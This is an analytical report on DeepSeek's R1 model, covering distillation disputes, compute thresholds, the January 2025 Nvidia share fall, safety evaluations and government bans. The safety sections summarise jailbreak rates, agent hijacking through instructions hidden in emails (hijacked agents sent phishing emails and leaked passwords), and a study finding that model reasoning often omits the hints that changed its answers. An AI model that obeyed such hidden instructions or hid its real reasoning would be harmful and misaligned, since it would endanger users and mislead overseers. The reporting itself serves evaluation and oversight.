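DeepSeek's case is much stronger for reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected it from the API and trained on it. R1-Zero learned from right-or-wrong rewards, which need no teacher model, and then generated the first drafts of the examples for R1. Others have since obtained similar gains with the same method. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had not been trained on OpenAI examples, but that the replications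 suggest DeepSeek did not need them. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called the rebuttal as convincing as any publication could make it.

The accusers have offered less evidence about R1 itself. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models, but they didn't show how they knew. In written testimony to the House committee in 2026, Yusuf Mahmood called R1 the product of the first highly publicised "distillation attack" and cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data. But every language model learns from external data, and *DeepSeek-R1* describes no deliberate use of OpenAI's answers.

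Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, breaking Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions. According to a summary of the evidence, *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*, DeepSeek held just over 150,000 of these exchanges, aimed at reasoning and chains of thought. Moonshot held more than 3.4 million and MiniMax more than 13 million.

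DeepSeek's share is thus about 1% of the total, but if the allegation is true, the company still gathered enough material to help train a later model. Other researchers had trained respectable reasoning models on 114,000 of R1's answers, and one team had managed with 1,000. The allegation is very little evidence about R1 itself, because Anthropic's first reasoning model came out a month after R1 did. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei had declined to take a position on the reports of distillation.

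Anthropic itself describes distillation as a widely used and legitimate method that developers routinely apply to their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusation for Fortune, described it as part of a long-running argument over where standard practice becomes fraud. DeepSeek's user agreement allows customers to distill R1, which is what OpenAI and Anthropic accuse DeepSeek of doing to their models. The complaint is therefore more about broken terms and fake accounts than about distillation.

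Most likely, V3-Base was trained on some OpenAI output from the web, as most models of the time must have been, and R1's reasoning came mainly from DeepSeek's own RL. How much the OpenAI output helped is unknown, but no public evidence suggests that DeepSeek needed it to build R1.

### Below the regulatory thresholds

Several laws use training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, to decide which models face extra requirements. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models above $10^{26}$ operations, until President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models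 passed later that year, also uses the $10^{26}$ threshold.

V3's pre-training used $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American ones. R1's RL adds little to this. Even Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero, which was far too high, would bring the total to only $3.9\times10^{24}$.

At V3's cost per operation, a developer could spend about $16 million on pre-training before reaching the European threshold, and about $160 million before reaching $10^{26}$ operations. A model somewhat better than R1 could therefore have stayed below both thresholds.

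The thresholds also rank models badly when training efficiency differs. Meta used about $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, more than ten times as many as V3 took. Only Llama is above the European threshold, although V3 was the stronger model. Distillation makes the problem worse, since a 32-billion-parameter model gained much of R1's ability from two or three passes over DeepSeek's examples, which took about $2\times10^{21}$ further operations.

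Compute is still useful to regulators because developers can estimate it before training starts, unlike benchmark scores, and the largest runs still tend to produce the most capable models. The AI Act also lets the European Commission designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. But if methods keep improving at anything like Amodei's rate, a fixed threshold that covers a given level of ability will stop covering it within a year or two.

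### Who can afford to raise the floor next

DeepSeek's two bills are a reasonable lower bound on what another developer would pay to repeat the work. The developer would have to rent about 2,000 GPUs for two months, at nearly $100,000 a day, and then 512 GPUs for less than two weeks. It would also have to gather its own data and hire people who could keep such a run going, but it could skip much of the research because DeepSeek published the results. Many technology companies and most governments could afford this.

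Starting from V3-Base is far cheaper. Its weights are public, so a developer would need only the reasoning stage, which cost DeepSeek $294,000 in GPU time. A start-up or a well-funded university laboratory could afford that. Very few developers tried it at full scale, which suggests that questions, checkers and software for RL on such a large model were harder to get than money.

The SemiAnalysis figures are a better guide to the cost of making the discoveries. Repeating R1 in 2026 would not raise the floor, because better open models already exist. Raising it means outperforming the best of them, which usually takes new methods, a larger run or both. Developers also have to pay for the experiments that fail. Far fewer of them can therefore do this repeatedly than could afford a single $6 million run, though several Chinese companies clearly can.

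The distillation dispute also matters for how much companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could slow the rise of the floor by policing their accounts. R1 suggests that keeping followers from training on closed models' answers would hinder them but not stop them from catching up, at least on tasks where a program can check the answers.

People who use the weights pay none of these costs. Training cost affects how often someone adds a better model to the published set $P(t)$, but it doesn't appear in the floor $F(t)$. Someone who downloads R1 has to pay for machines to run it, or for a host that has them, and would pay the same whether DeepSeek had spent $6 million or $1 billion on the model.

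## The stock market fall of 27 January 2025

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after R1 came out, Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company had before. Shares in the chip designer fell 17%, from $142.62 at Friday's close to $118.42. Athrappully (2025) gives the closing price as $118.51. A Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore puts the loss at $589 billion, and a Reuters story in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, puts it at $593 billion. The previous record, about $279 billion in September 2024, was also Nvidia's.

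Shares in other companies that supply AI data centres also fell. Broadcom, which also designs chips, lost 17%, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, lost 7%, according to Exame (2026). Exame also mistakenly attributes Nvidia's loss of almost $600 billion to Broadcom. Intuition's *DeepSeek’s market shock* puts Broadcom's loss at $194.9 billion. Shares in American electricity companies had risen because investors expected data centres to need a great deal of power. Morningstar's *AI Stock Rout* reports that Vistra fell by more than 28% and Constellation Energy by 20.8%. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by only 1.5%.

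### Why it took a week

R1's weights, scores and prices had been public since 20 January, and V3's training cost since 26 December. If share prices quickly reflect public information, Nvidia's should have fallen earlier. American markets were closed on 20 January for a holiday, but investors had four trading days to react before the weekend.

*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's app reached first place among free apps in Apple's US store on Sunday 26 January, when the stock market was closed. Google searches for DeepSeek in the United States jumped on the release date and kept climbing until 28 January. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) describes the same delay in public attention, with machine-learning specialists paying attention at once and the general public a week later.

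Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, also attributes the delay to the time adoption figures and outside analyses took to circulate. This seems right, since few fund managers read technical reports about RL, and a company's claims about its own model are easy to ignore. By Monday they could see that specialists took R1 seriously and that the public was downloading the app. Almost all the information they had about the cost of training had been public since December.

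The delay makes R1's effect harder to measure. A researcher who counts from 20 January includes several days of unrelated news, such as Donald Trump's inauguration, while choosing 27 January because prices fell that day is certain to produce a large effect. Taboga follows market commentary in using the closing prices of 24 and 27 January, and warns that the resulting figures do not estimate what R1 caused.

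### Cheap training, China or high prices

The usual explanation is that investors thought cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. If a company could train a leading model for about $6 million, the large technology companies might need fewer chips. Whether the figure covered all of DeepSeek's costs mattered little that day, as long as investors believed it.

Others attributed the fall to surprise that a Chinese competitor could threaten the future profits of American companies, which had seemed safely ahead. Another possible explanation is that Nvidia's shares were so expensive that any bad news would have caused the fall. They had risen by more than 480% in two years, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Nvidia loses more than $500 billion in market value*.

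These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different winners and losers. Cheaper computing should hurt companies that sell it and help those that buy it, while a Chinese challenge should hurt the owners of American models most.

Zhao tested this with an event study, which compares each share's actual return with the return that its usual behaviour would predict. The difference, added up over the days around the event, is the cumulative abnormal return:

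$$\mathrm{CAR}_i=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\big(R_{i,t}-\hat R_{i,t}\big).$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the return on share $i$ on day $t$, and $\hat R_{i,t}$ is the return predicted from how the whole market, small companies and cheaply priced companies performed that day. The six trading days run from 21 to 28 January.

Zhao at first left out AI developers and hardware makers and divided the remaining American companies by whether they had mentioned generative AI on an earnings call in 2023 or 2024. The companies that had mentioned it gained 1.2% relative to those that had not. Zhao values this gain at about $200 billion across 733 companies, or a third of Nvidia's loss. The large AI developers and the computer and electronics makers lost 4.6% on average.

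So investors seem to have expected money to move from sellers of AI to its users, as the cheap-computing explanation predicts. Zhao found no comparable effect when sorting companies by how often they discussed tariffs, or when using the six trading days before the release. The gains also did not reverse over the following month, which counts against brief enthusiasm as the cause. However, the paper is preliminary, and companies that talk about AI on earnings calls may differ from other companies in other ways.

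The China explanation fits the evidence less well. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, fell by only 2.1% on the Monday, and Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, rose by 0.2%. Meta rose by 1.9% even though it had been the leading American publisher of open models. Chinese shares did gain. Zhao found a larger effect on AI-exposed companies in China than in the United States, and *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch* (2025) reports a positive reaction among 152 Chinese companies in the AI industry. But these gains also fit the idea that users benefit, since ChatGPT was not available in China and many companies there got a strong model for the first time.

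Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 is a useful comparison, because K3 was another Chinese model near the frontier but was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, almost seven times R1's price. Taboga gives these changes in share prices and indices:

| | R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
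| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | not listed | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by the same amount both times, but in July 2026 the shares that fell most were those of two Chinese developers that sold models much like K3. If surprise at China's abilities had been the main cause in January 2025, Nvidia's shares should have fallen about as much after K3. The comparison is imperfect because R1 had already given investors a chance to get used to capable Chinese models, and the July dates overlap with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

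High valuations explain the size of the fall better than its pattern. In the simplest model of a share price, a company pays out cash $C$ next year, the payments grow at rate $g$ for ever, and investors require a return of $r$. The price is then

$$P=\frac{C}{r-g}.$$

If $r-g$ is 3 percentage points, a cut of 0.6 points in expected growth lowers the price by 17%, because $3/3.6\approx0.83$. If $r-g$ is 8 points, it takes a cut of 1.6 points to lower the price by as much. Investors who pay a high price for growth therefore lose a lot when expected growth falls slightly. Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* makes a similar point about American shares, whose returns had come to depend on a few very large technology companies.

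A general loss of faith in expensive AI shares should have hurt Meta too, but its shares did not fall. *Markets caught in cross-currents*, the March 2025 review by the Bank for International Settlements, notes that share valuations were still high at the end of its review period. New models do not normally cause such falls. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that the shares most exposed to AI usually did better than the least exposed around 29 release dates. The best explanation is that the claim of cheap training determined which shares fell, and high valuations made the fall so large.

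### Nvidia's recovery

By the next day, Wall Street analysts were calling the reaction overdone (Confino, 2025, *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*). Realtid, a Swedish business site, says Nvidia's shares recovered within weeks. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Exame counts seven DeepSeek model updates in the year after the fall, none of which caused a similar drop.

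The large buyers of chips did not cut back. In the week of the fall, Meta and Microsoft repeated their plans to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, according to Blockworks' *Friday paradoxical charts*. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

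Anyone who sold Nvidia on 27 January because they expected its customers to buy fewer chips was therefore wrong about the next two years. The headline of Reinicke's Washington Post article, *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*, is fair about demand. It is less clear that the sellers were wrong about the price, given what happened in November 2026.

### Does cheaper AI raise demand for chips?

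Many people argued at the time that R1 was good news for Nvidia because more efficient AI would increase demand. Fortune (2025) carried the argument on the day of the fall, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made it that week. It goes back to the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power found many new uses. Axios' *The paradox at the heart of the AI debate* (2025) applied the same reasoning to electricity companies, which had lost more than $40 billion that Monday.

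Whether this "Jevons paradox" holds depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose better methods let a chip do $e$ times as much work, and the price of AI falls by the same factor. If the price elasticity of demand is $\varepsilon$, people use $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as much AI, but each unit needs only $1/e$ as much chip time. Demand for chips changes by a factor of

$$e^{\varepsilon}\times\frac{1}{e}=e^{\varepsilon-1}.$$

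If efficiency rises fourfold, demand for chips halves when $\varepsilon=0.5$, stays the same when $\varepsilon=1$, and doubles when $\varepsilon=1.5$. The investors who sold Nvidia were in effect betting that $\varepsilon$ was below 1.

*Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) quotes Nvidia's reply, which called R1 "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling". This means using more computing power on each answer, which the formula leaves out. R1 was cheap to train but wrote long answers, so a chip maker could lose sales for training and regain them when people used the model.

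Taboga thinks usage since then shows the Jevons paradox in practice. Weekly traffic on OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% to 23%, but their volume still grew almost fortyfold.

This shows that cheap open models did not stop demand from growing, but not that they caused the growth. Models improved a great deal over those eighteen months, and people would have used them more even at the old prices. Developers also bought chips to avoid falling behind each other. Estimating $\varepsilon$ would require knowing how much AI people would have used if prices had fallen but abilities had stayed the same, and nobody knows that. Meta and Microsoft confirmed their budgets within days of the fall, too early to be responding to any extra use that R1 had caused. Capital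 spending also depends on the demand companies expect, and they may turn out to have built too much.

### November 2026 and the one-day record

Investors took that last possibility more seriously in the autumn of 2026. Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October, when the company was worth $5.78 trillion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. They fell sharply in November, at first because investors doubted that spending on data centres would pay off, and later also because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned.

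| Date | Fall by the close | Market value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | 17% | $589 billion |
| 5 November 2026 | 9.3% | about $448 billion |
| 12 November 2026 | 4.3% | about $182 billion |
| 20 November 2026 | nearly 14% | about $480 billion |
| 24 November 2026 | 5.9% | about $233 billion |

None of these losses broke the record. The closest came on 12 November, the day Huang resigned, when Nvidia lost up to $601 billion in market value during trading, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia market value sinks below US$4 trillion after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*. The shares then recovered most of that loss, and Jagran Josh's *NVIDIA Stock Crash* (2026) gives the loss at the close.

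Gupta's *Nvidia stock crash* calls the fall of 20 November a "record wipeout" in its headline, but the dollar figure in the table is calculated from published prices. Nvidia closed at $155.38 on 24 November after falling 5.86%, so its previous close was about $165. That close followed a 33% jump on 23 November, when Nvidia reinstated Huang, so the shares must have closed at about $124 on 20 November and $144 the day before. A loss of $20 on each of some 24 billion shares is about $480 billion.

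Al Bayan's *«إنفيديا» تخسر 600 مليار دولار في أسبوع* (2026) cites Dow Jones Market Data for Nvidia's record weekly loss in market value, $573 billion in the week to 13 November. Nvidia lost more than that on 27 January 2025 alone, so it must have recovered some of that value later in that January week.

Nvidia's shares traded at $143.78 on the morning of 25 November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. That was within 1% of the price on the Friday before the DeepSeek fall. Yet Nvidia had just reported more than $100 billion in revenue for a single quarter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The stock market is still $5 trillion below its AI-fueled peak*). Its sales had more than doubled since early 2025 while its share price was almost unchanged, so the price is a poor guide even to demand for Nvidia's own products.

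### What a share price can reveal about the capability floor

The fall is an even poorer guide to the capability floor. V3 raised the floor in December 2024 without any comparable fall. R1 raised it again on 20 January, a week before the crash, and the May 2025 update raised it further with no similar reaction. In July 2026, investors sold shares in K3's competitors before Moonshot had published K3's weights, so K3 had not yet raised the floor.

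This is to be expected, because a share price depends on a company's future profits. People who download an open model still need chips to run it, so Nvidia can gain or lose from a higher capability floor. Developers that sell a similar model are more exposed, which may be why shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell so far. OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares in January 2025, so there was no direct market measure of how investors thought R1 had affected them.

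Zhao's results for AI users are more informative. The gains were larger for companies that were short of money and for those with more confidential information to protect. DeepSeek's low API prices could explain the first result but not the second, since a company that is afraid to send its secrets to OpenAI is unlikely to send them to DeepSeek and would want to run the model on its own machines. Some investors therefore seem to have valued the open weights themselves. This is evidence of what they expected companies to do with R1, not of what companies could do or did.

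## Misuse tests and government bans after the release

A higher capability floor is dangerous only if it includes abilities that help people do serious harm. R1 could have raised the floor in competition mathematics without helping anyone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Most safety tests of R1 measure how often it answers requests it should refuse, which does not directly show whether it has these harmful abilities.

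Let $w$ be the chance that a model answers a harmful request. Let $u$ be the amount by which the answer raises the user's chance of success, compared with what they could have done using other models, search engines and textbooks. The danger the model adds per request is then roughly

$$w\times u.$$

A company that offers R1 to the public should care a lot about $w$. But anyone with the weights can train away the refusals and bring $w$ close to 1, so the danger from a downloaded copy depends almost entirely on $u$. Bengio and colleagues call this "marginal risk" and use it to judge open releases in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

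### DeepSeek's own evaluation

DeepSeek published a safety evaluation of R1 in September 2025, eight months after releasing the weights. It rated the model's safety as moderate without an external filter, comparable to GPT-4o's, and much better with one. When a user's message contains a word from a fixed list, DeepSeek's filter sends the exchange to V3 along with 11 safety rules, and DeepSeek withdraws the answer if V3 finds that it breaks one. The filter runs on DeepSeek's servers, so people who download R1 don't get it.

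For the main test, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions across the two languages. A version of GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. DeepSeek then repeated the test with jailbreaks (instructions designed to get a model to ignore its safety training) drawn from a collection of 2,232.

| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
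|---|---|---|
| R1, no filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3, no filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

"Comparable to GPT-4o" is a fair description for plain questions, but unfiltered R1 gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o to jailbreaks. It also did worse than V3. The figures for American models include any filters their developers run, so the comparison is unfair to R1 as a model. It is still the right comparison for the capability floor, because people can download R1 without filters.

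The filter worked mostly by refusing. With it, R1 turned down 87.3% of the jailbreak requests and 27.3% of the plain ones.

DeepSeek also used six public safety tests, on which unfiltered R1 averaged 85.9 out of 100 and GPT-4o 92.2. The whole gap comes from HarmBench, where R1 scored 35.0 and GPT-4o 72.7. DeepSeek says R1 did badly there on copyright-related requests, such as for the lyrics of a famous song. If that is the main reason, the low score has little to do with dangerous capability. On questions translated into 50 languages, unfiltered R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%.

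DeepSeek concedes that a jailbroken R1 can produce dangerous material such as plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that further fine-tuning could weaken the model's protections. But it did not measure how workable the plans were. GPT-4o judged only whether an answer was acceptable, so the whole evaluation is about $w$.

### The American government's evaluation

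The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared R1, R1-0528 and DeepSeek's later V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released on 30 September 2025, reports that R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI calls R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the original R1 presumably did no better.

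There is some reason to be wary of this result, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. But DeepSeek, which had the opposite interest, got 85.9% for the original R1 with different questions and jailbreaks. Researchers at Cisco had earlier reported that R1 blocked none of the harmful prompts in their test. It is safe to conclude that R1's refusals were easy to get around even without retraining.

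CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that an agent (a model using software tools) reads. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. Hijacking endangers people who use DeepSeek's models, whereas the worry about a raised floor is mainly that those people might harm others.

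CAISI tested whether models could carry out computer attacks, as well as whether they would. The figures below come from a later NIST assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known security flaws in web software, and Cybench uses problems from hacking competitions.

| Model | Weights | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Open | 26.7 | 16.7 |
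| R1-0528 | Open | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| gpt-oss | Open | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| Opus 4 | Closed | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 65.6 | 73.5 |

R1 complied with harmful requests but was not very capable of carrying them out. Its score on Cybench was less than a quarter of GPT-5's, though GPT-5 came out more than six months later. The table doesn't include o1 or V3, so it doesn't show how much R1 added in January 2025. METR's results suggest it added little, because R1 was hardly better than V3 at long computer tasks, and an attack on a real network is a long computer task.

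Whatever R1 added was soon out of date, and an attacker today would have no reason to choose the January 2025 version. R1-0528 more than doubled R1's Cybench score in four months, and in August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, which beat R1 on both tests. By 2026 the floor was far higher. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 in security work, as did AISI on its short tasks. NIST adds that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

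### Biological weapons

In an interview published in *ChinaTalk* on 5 February (Schneider, 2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said DeepSeek's model had done worse than any other model Anthropic had tested on whether it would generate information about biological weapons. He said it had nothing to block such requests. He also said he did not think DeepSeek's models were dangerous in this way yet, though later ones might be.

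This is hard to treat as strong evidence. All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance* notes that Amodei did not identify the DeepSeek model or explain the technical details of the test, and that neither company answered questions about it. Amodei was also a competitor who wanted tighter export controls, so he was not a neutral judge. Even taken at face value, his account describes a high $w$ and, by his own judgement, a low $u$.

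DeepSeek's evaluation also leaves the question open. The company's filter rules mention controlled biochemicals, but DeepSeek groups the results into four broad categories and gives no separate score for biological weapons.

A direct test of $u$ would give some beginners access to R1 and others only the internet, then compare how far each group got with a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Anthropic, DeepSeek and CAISI did not report running such a test with R1. R1's 12-point lead over V3 on GPQA Diamond is some indirect evidence that it explained biology and chemistry better than V3 did. But a person making a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. R1 may have raised the floor slightly here, but nobody has shown that it did.

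### Documented misuse

None of these evaluations identifies a real attack that used R1, either from downloaded weights or through DeepSeek's service. The American government's later order against DeepSeek doesn't appear to rest on one either. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* quotes Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin as writing that using the models "may result in the transfer of sensitive data" to China. He encouraged agencies to watch their networks for unusual activity, but the reported reasons for the order all concern potential harm.

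Officials have made a more definite accusation about how DeepSeek builds its models, as opposed to what other people have done with R1. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek among six Chinese companies linked to large-scale distillation of American models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*.

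The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that there were none. Anthropic could count the exchanges it alleges DeepSeek had with Claude because they passed through Anthropic's servers. DeepSeek could likewise search its records for criminals using its service. But when someone runs R1 on a private machine, no company has a record, and investigators would probably learn of it only by seizing the machine or finding traces of the model in an attacker's software. Small-scale misuse of the weights could easily have gone unnoticed, though a catastrophe would have been much harder to miss.

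### What safety researchers gained

Open weights also help people who want to make AI safer. METR tested R1 on another company's servers without DeepSeek's involvement. In 2026, CAISI went further and hosted DeepSeek's V4 itself on rented GPUs. According to NIST, CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond result to check that it had set the model up correctly.

Researchers can test closed models too, as CAISI did with GPT-5, but they usually have to send every question to the developer. CAISI built some private benchmarks with other federal agencies, and it would probably not want to send those to a server in China. A laboratory with its own copy of a model can also test it without the company's filter, retrain it to see how quickly the refusals disappear, and examine the calculations inside it. Other researchers can repeat the experiment on the same model years later, even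 if the developer has retired it.

DeepSeek tested R1 on HarmBench without the filter and gave it a safety score of 35.0 for the whole response, including the reasoning, and 58.0 for the final answer alone. So R1 often wrote unacceptable material while reasoning and then left it out of its answer. Outsiders could make the same comparison because R1's chain of thought was visible, but they could not do so for o1, whose reasoning OpenAI hid.

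In 2025, Anthropic used R1 to study a related problem, whether a model's written reasoning reveals what led to its answer. Its researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, R1 mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 39% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 25%. The result matters to anyone who hopes to catch a misbehaving model by reading its chain of thought, and including R1 showed that the problem was not limited to Anthropic's models.

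Some of these benefits did not require DeepSeek to publish the weights. The study of hints, for example, needed only the model's reasoning, which DeepSeek's API also returned. A developer could get some of the other benefits with less risk by giving selected researchers access to a model's weights under contract. The researchers would then depend on the developer's permission, which is a serious drawback if their findings are likely to embarrass the developer.

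### What the bans cover

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within days of its rise to fame. NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* dates the first block by a Pentagon agency to 28 January 2025, the day after the stock market fell. The US Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred DeepSeek from government devices, as did states including Texas and Virginia. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access to it on their computers in February. Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* lists bans or restrictions on officials' use of DeepSeek in seven other places, including Italy, Taiwan and India.

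Most of these measures were about data. People who use DeepSeek's app or website send their questions to servers in China, where the authorities have wide legal powers to demand information from companies. Someone who runs R1 on their own machine sends no data to DeepSeek. Banning the weights as well is therefore a separate question, and governments have answered it differently.

On 4 February 2025, Australia's federal government ordered federal bodies to remove "DeepSeek products, applications and web services" from their systems and devices and prevent anyone from using or installing them. This is according to a summary in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, a list of orders under the government's protective security rules. The summary doesn't mention downloaded weights.

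Two Australian states followed with their own rules, which exempt some open-source models that agencies run themselves. The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* lists DeepSeek's extensive data collection and its exposure to a foreign government's demands as the risks to manage. It exempts open-source language models that an agency runs on a government system with suitable precautions, provided "the entire codebase is available for inspection". The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* has the same exemption in the same words. R1 may not qualify, because DeepSeek did not publish the full training code and nobody can read 671 billion parameters the way they would read a program. But the exemption shows that both states saw the hosted service as the main problem.

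The US defence authorization act for 2026 is much broader. According to the text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, it bans from Defense Department systems "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the department. The ban applies regardless of who hosts the model, so it covers a copy of R1 on an American computer with no internet connection. It presumably also covers the six distilled models. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes including scientific research and national security testing.

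The Department of Homeland Security extended the restrictions to civilian agencies in an order issued on 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October. Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) explains that agencies must also remove third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That phrase seems to cover models such as Perplexity's R1 1776, but it is less clear whether it covers models that others trained on R1's answers. Contractors must make reasonable inquiries and report anything they find within three business days, which may be difficult when so many models have some connection to R1. The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the civilian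 order as the broadest of the three.

| Measure | Who must comply | DeepSeek's app and service | Weights run locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Australian and Victorian rules | State government bodies | Banned | Exempt under some conditions |
| US defence act for 2026 | Defense Department, and contractors in their work for it | Banned | Banned |
| DHS order of July 2026 | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Banned | Banned, along with products built on them |

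The DHS order is broader than most of the reasons for it. Servers in China, the personal details collected at sign-up and flaws in the iPhone app all concern DeepSeek's own service. CAISI's hijacking results are a better argument for keeping the weights out of government systems, because an agent built on R1-0528 is just as easy to hijack when it runs on an American server.

### Whether copies stayed available

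None of these measures applies to the general public. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the DHS order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek's products. The Australian rules cover government systems, and South Australia's explicitly exclude personal devices.

R1 remained easy to get. R1 1776 and NVIDIA's hosted copy of R1-0528 appeared after the first bans, and Hugging Face still hosted R1's original weights in late 2025. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing sites rose by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and NIST's evaluation that autumn, as restrictions on officials spread.

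This fits the claim that a release is permanent, but it is a weak test because none of these governments tried to withdraw R1 from the public. They did not order Hugging Face to delete the files or American cloud companies to stop running them. The effect of such an order would probably have depended on the size of the model. A court could order the hosts that most users of full R1 rely on to stop serving it, but no government could find every copy of the 32-billion-parameter distilled model. A strictly enforced ban might therefore have made R1 much harder to use in one country without making it unavailable everywhere.

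R1's weak safeguards are also permanent, because the somewhat more secure model DeepSeek released in May 2025 did not change the copies of R1 that people already had. Stronger refusals would have provided only limited protection, because users who host an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards however robust they are, as NIST notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2.
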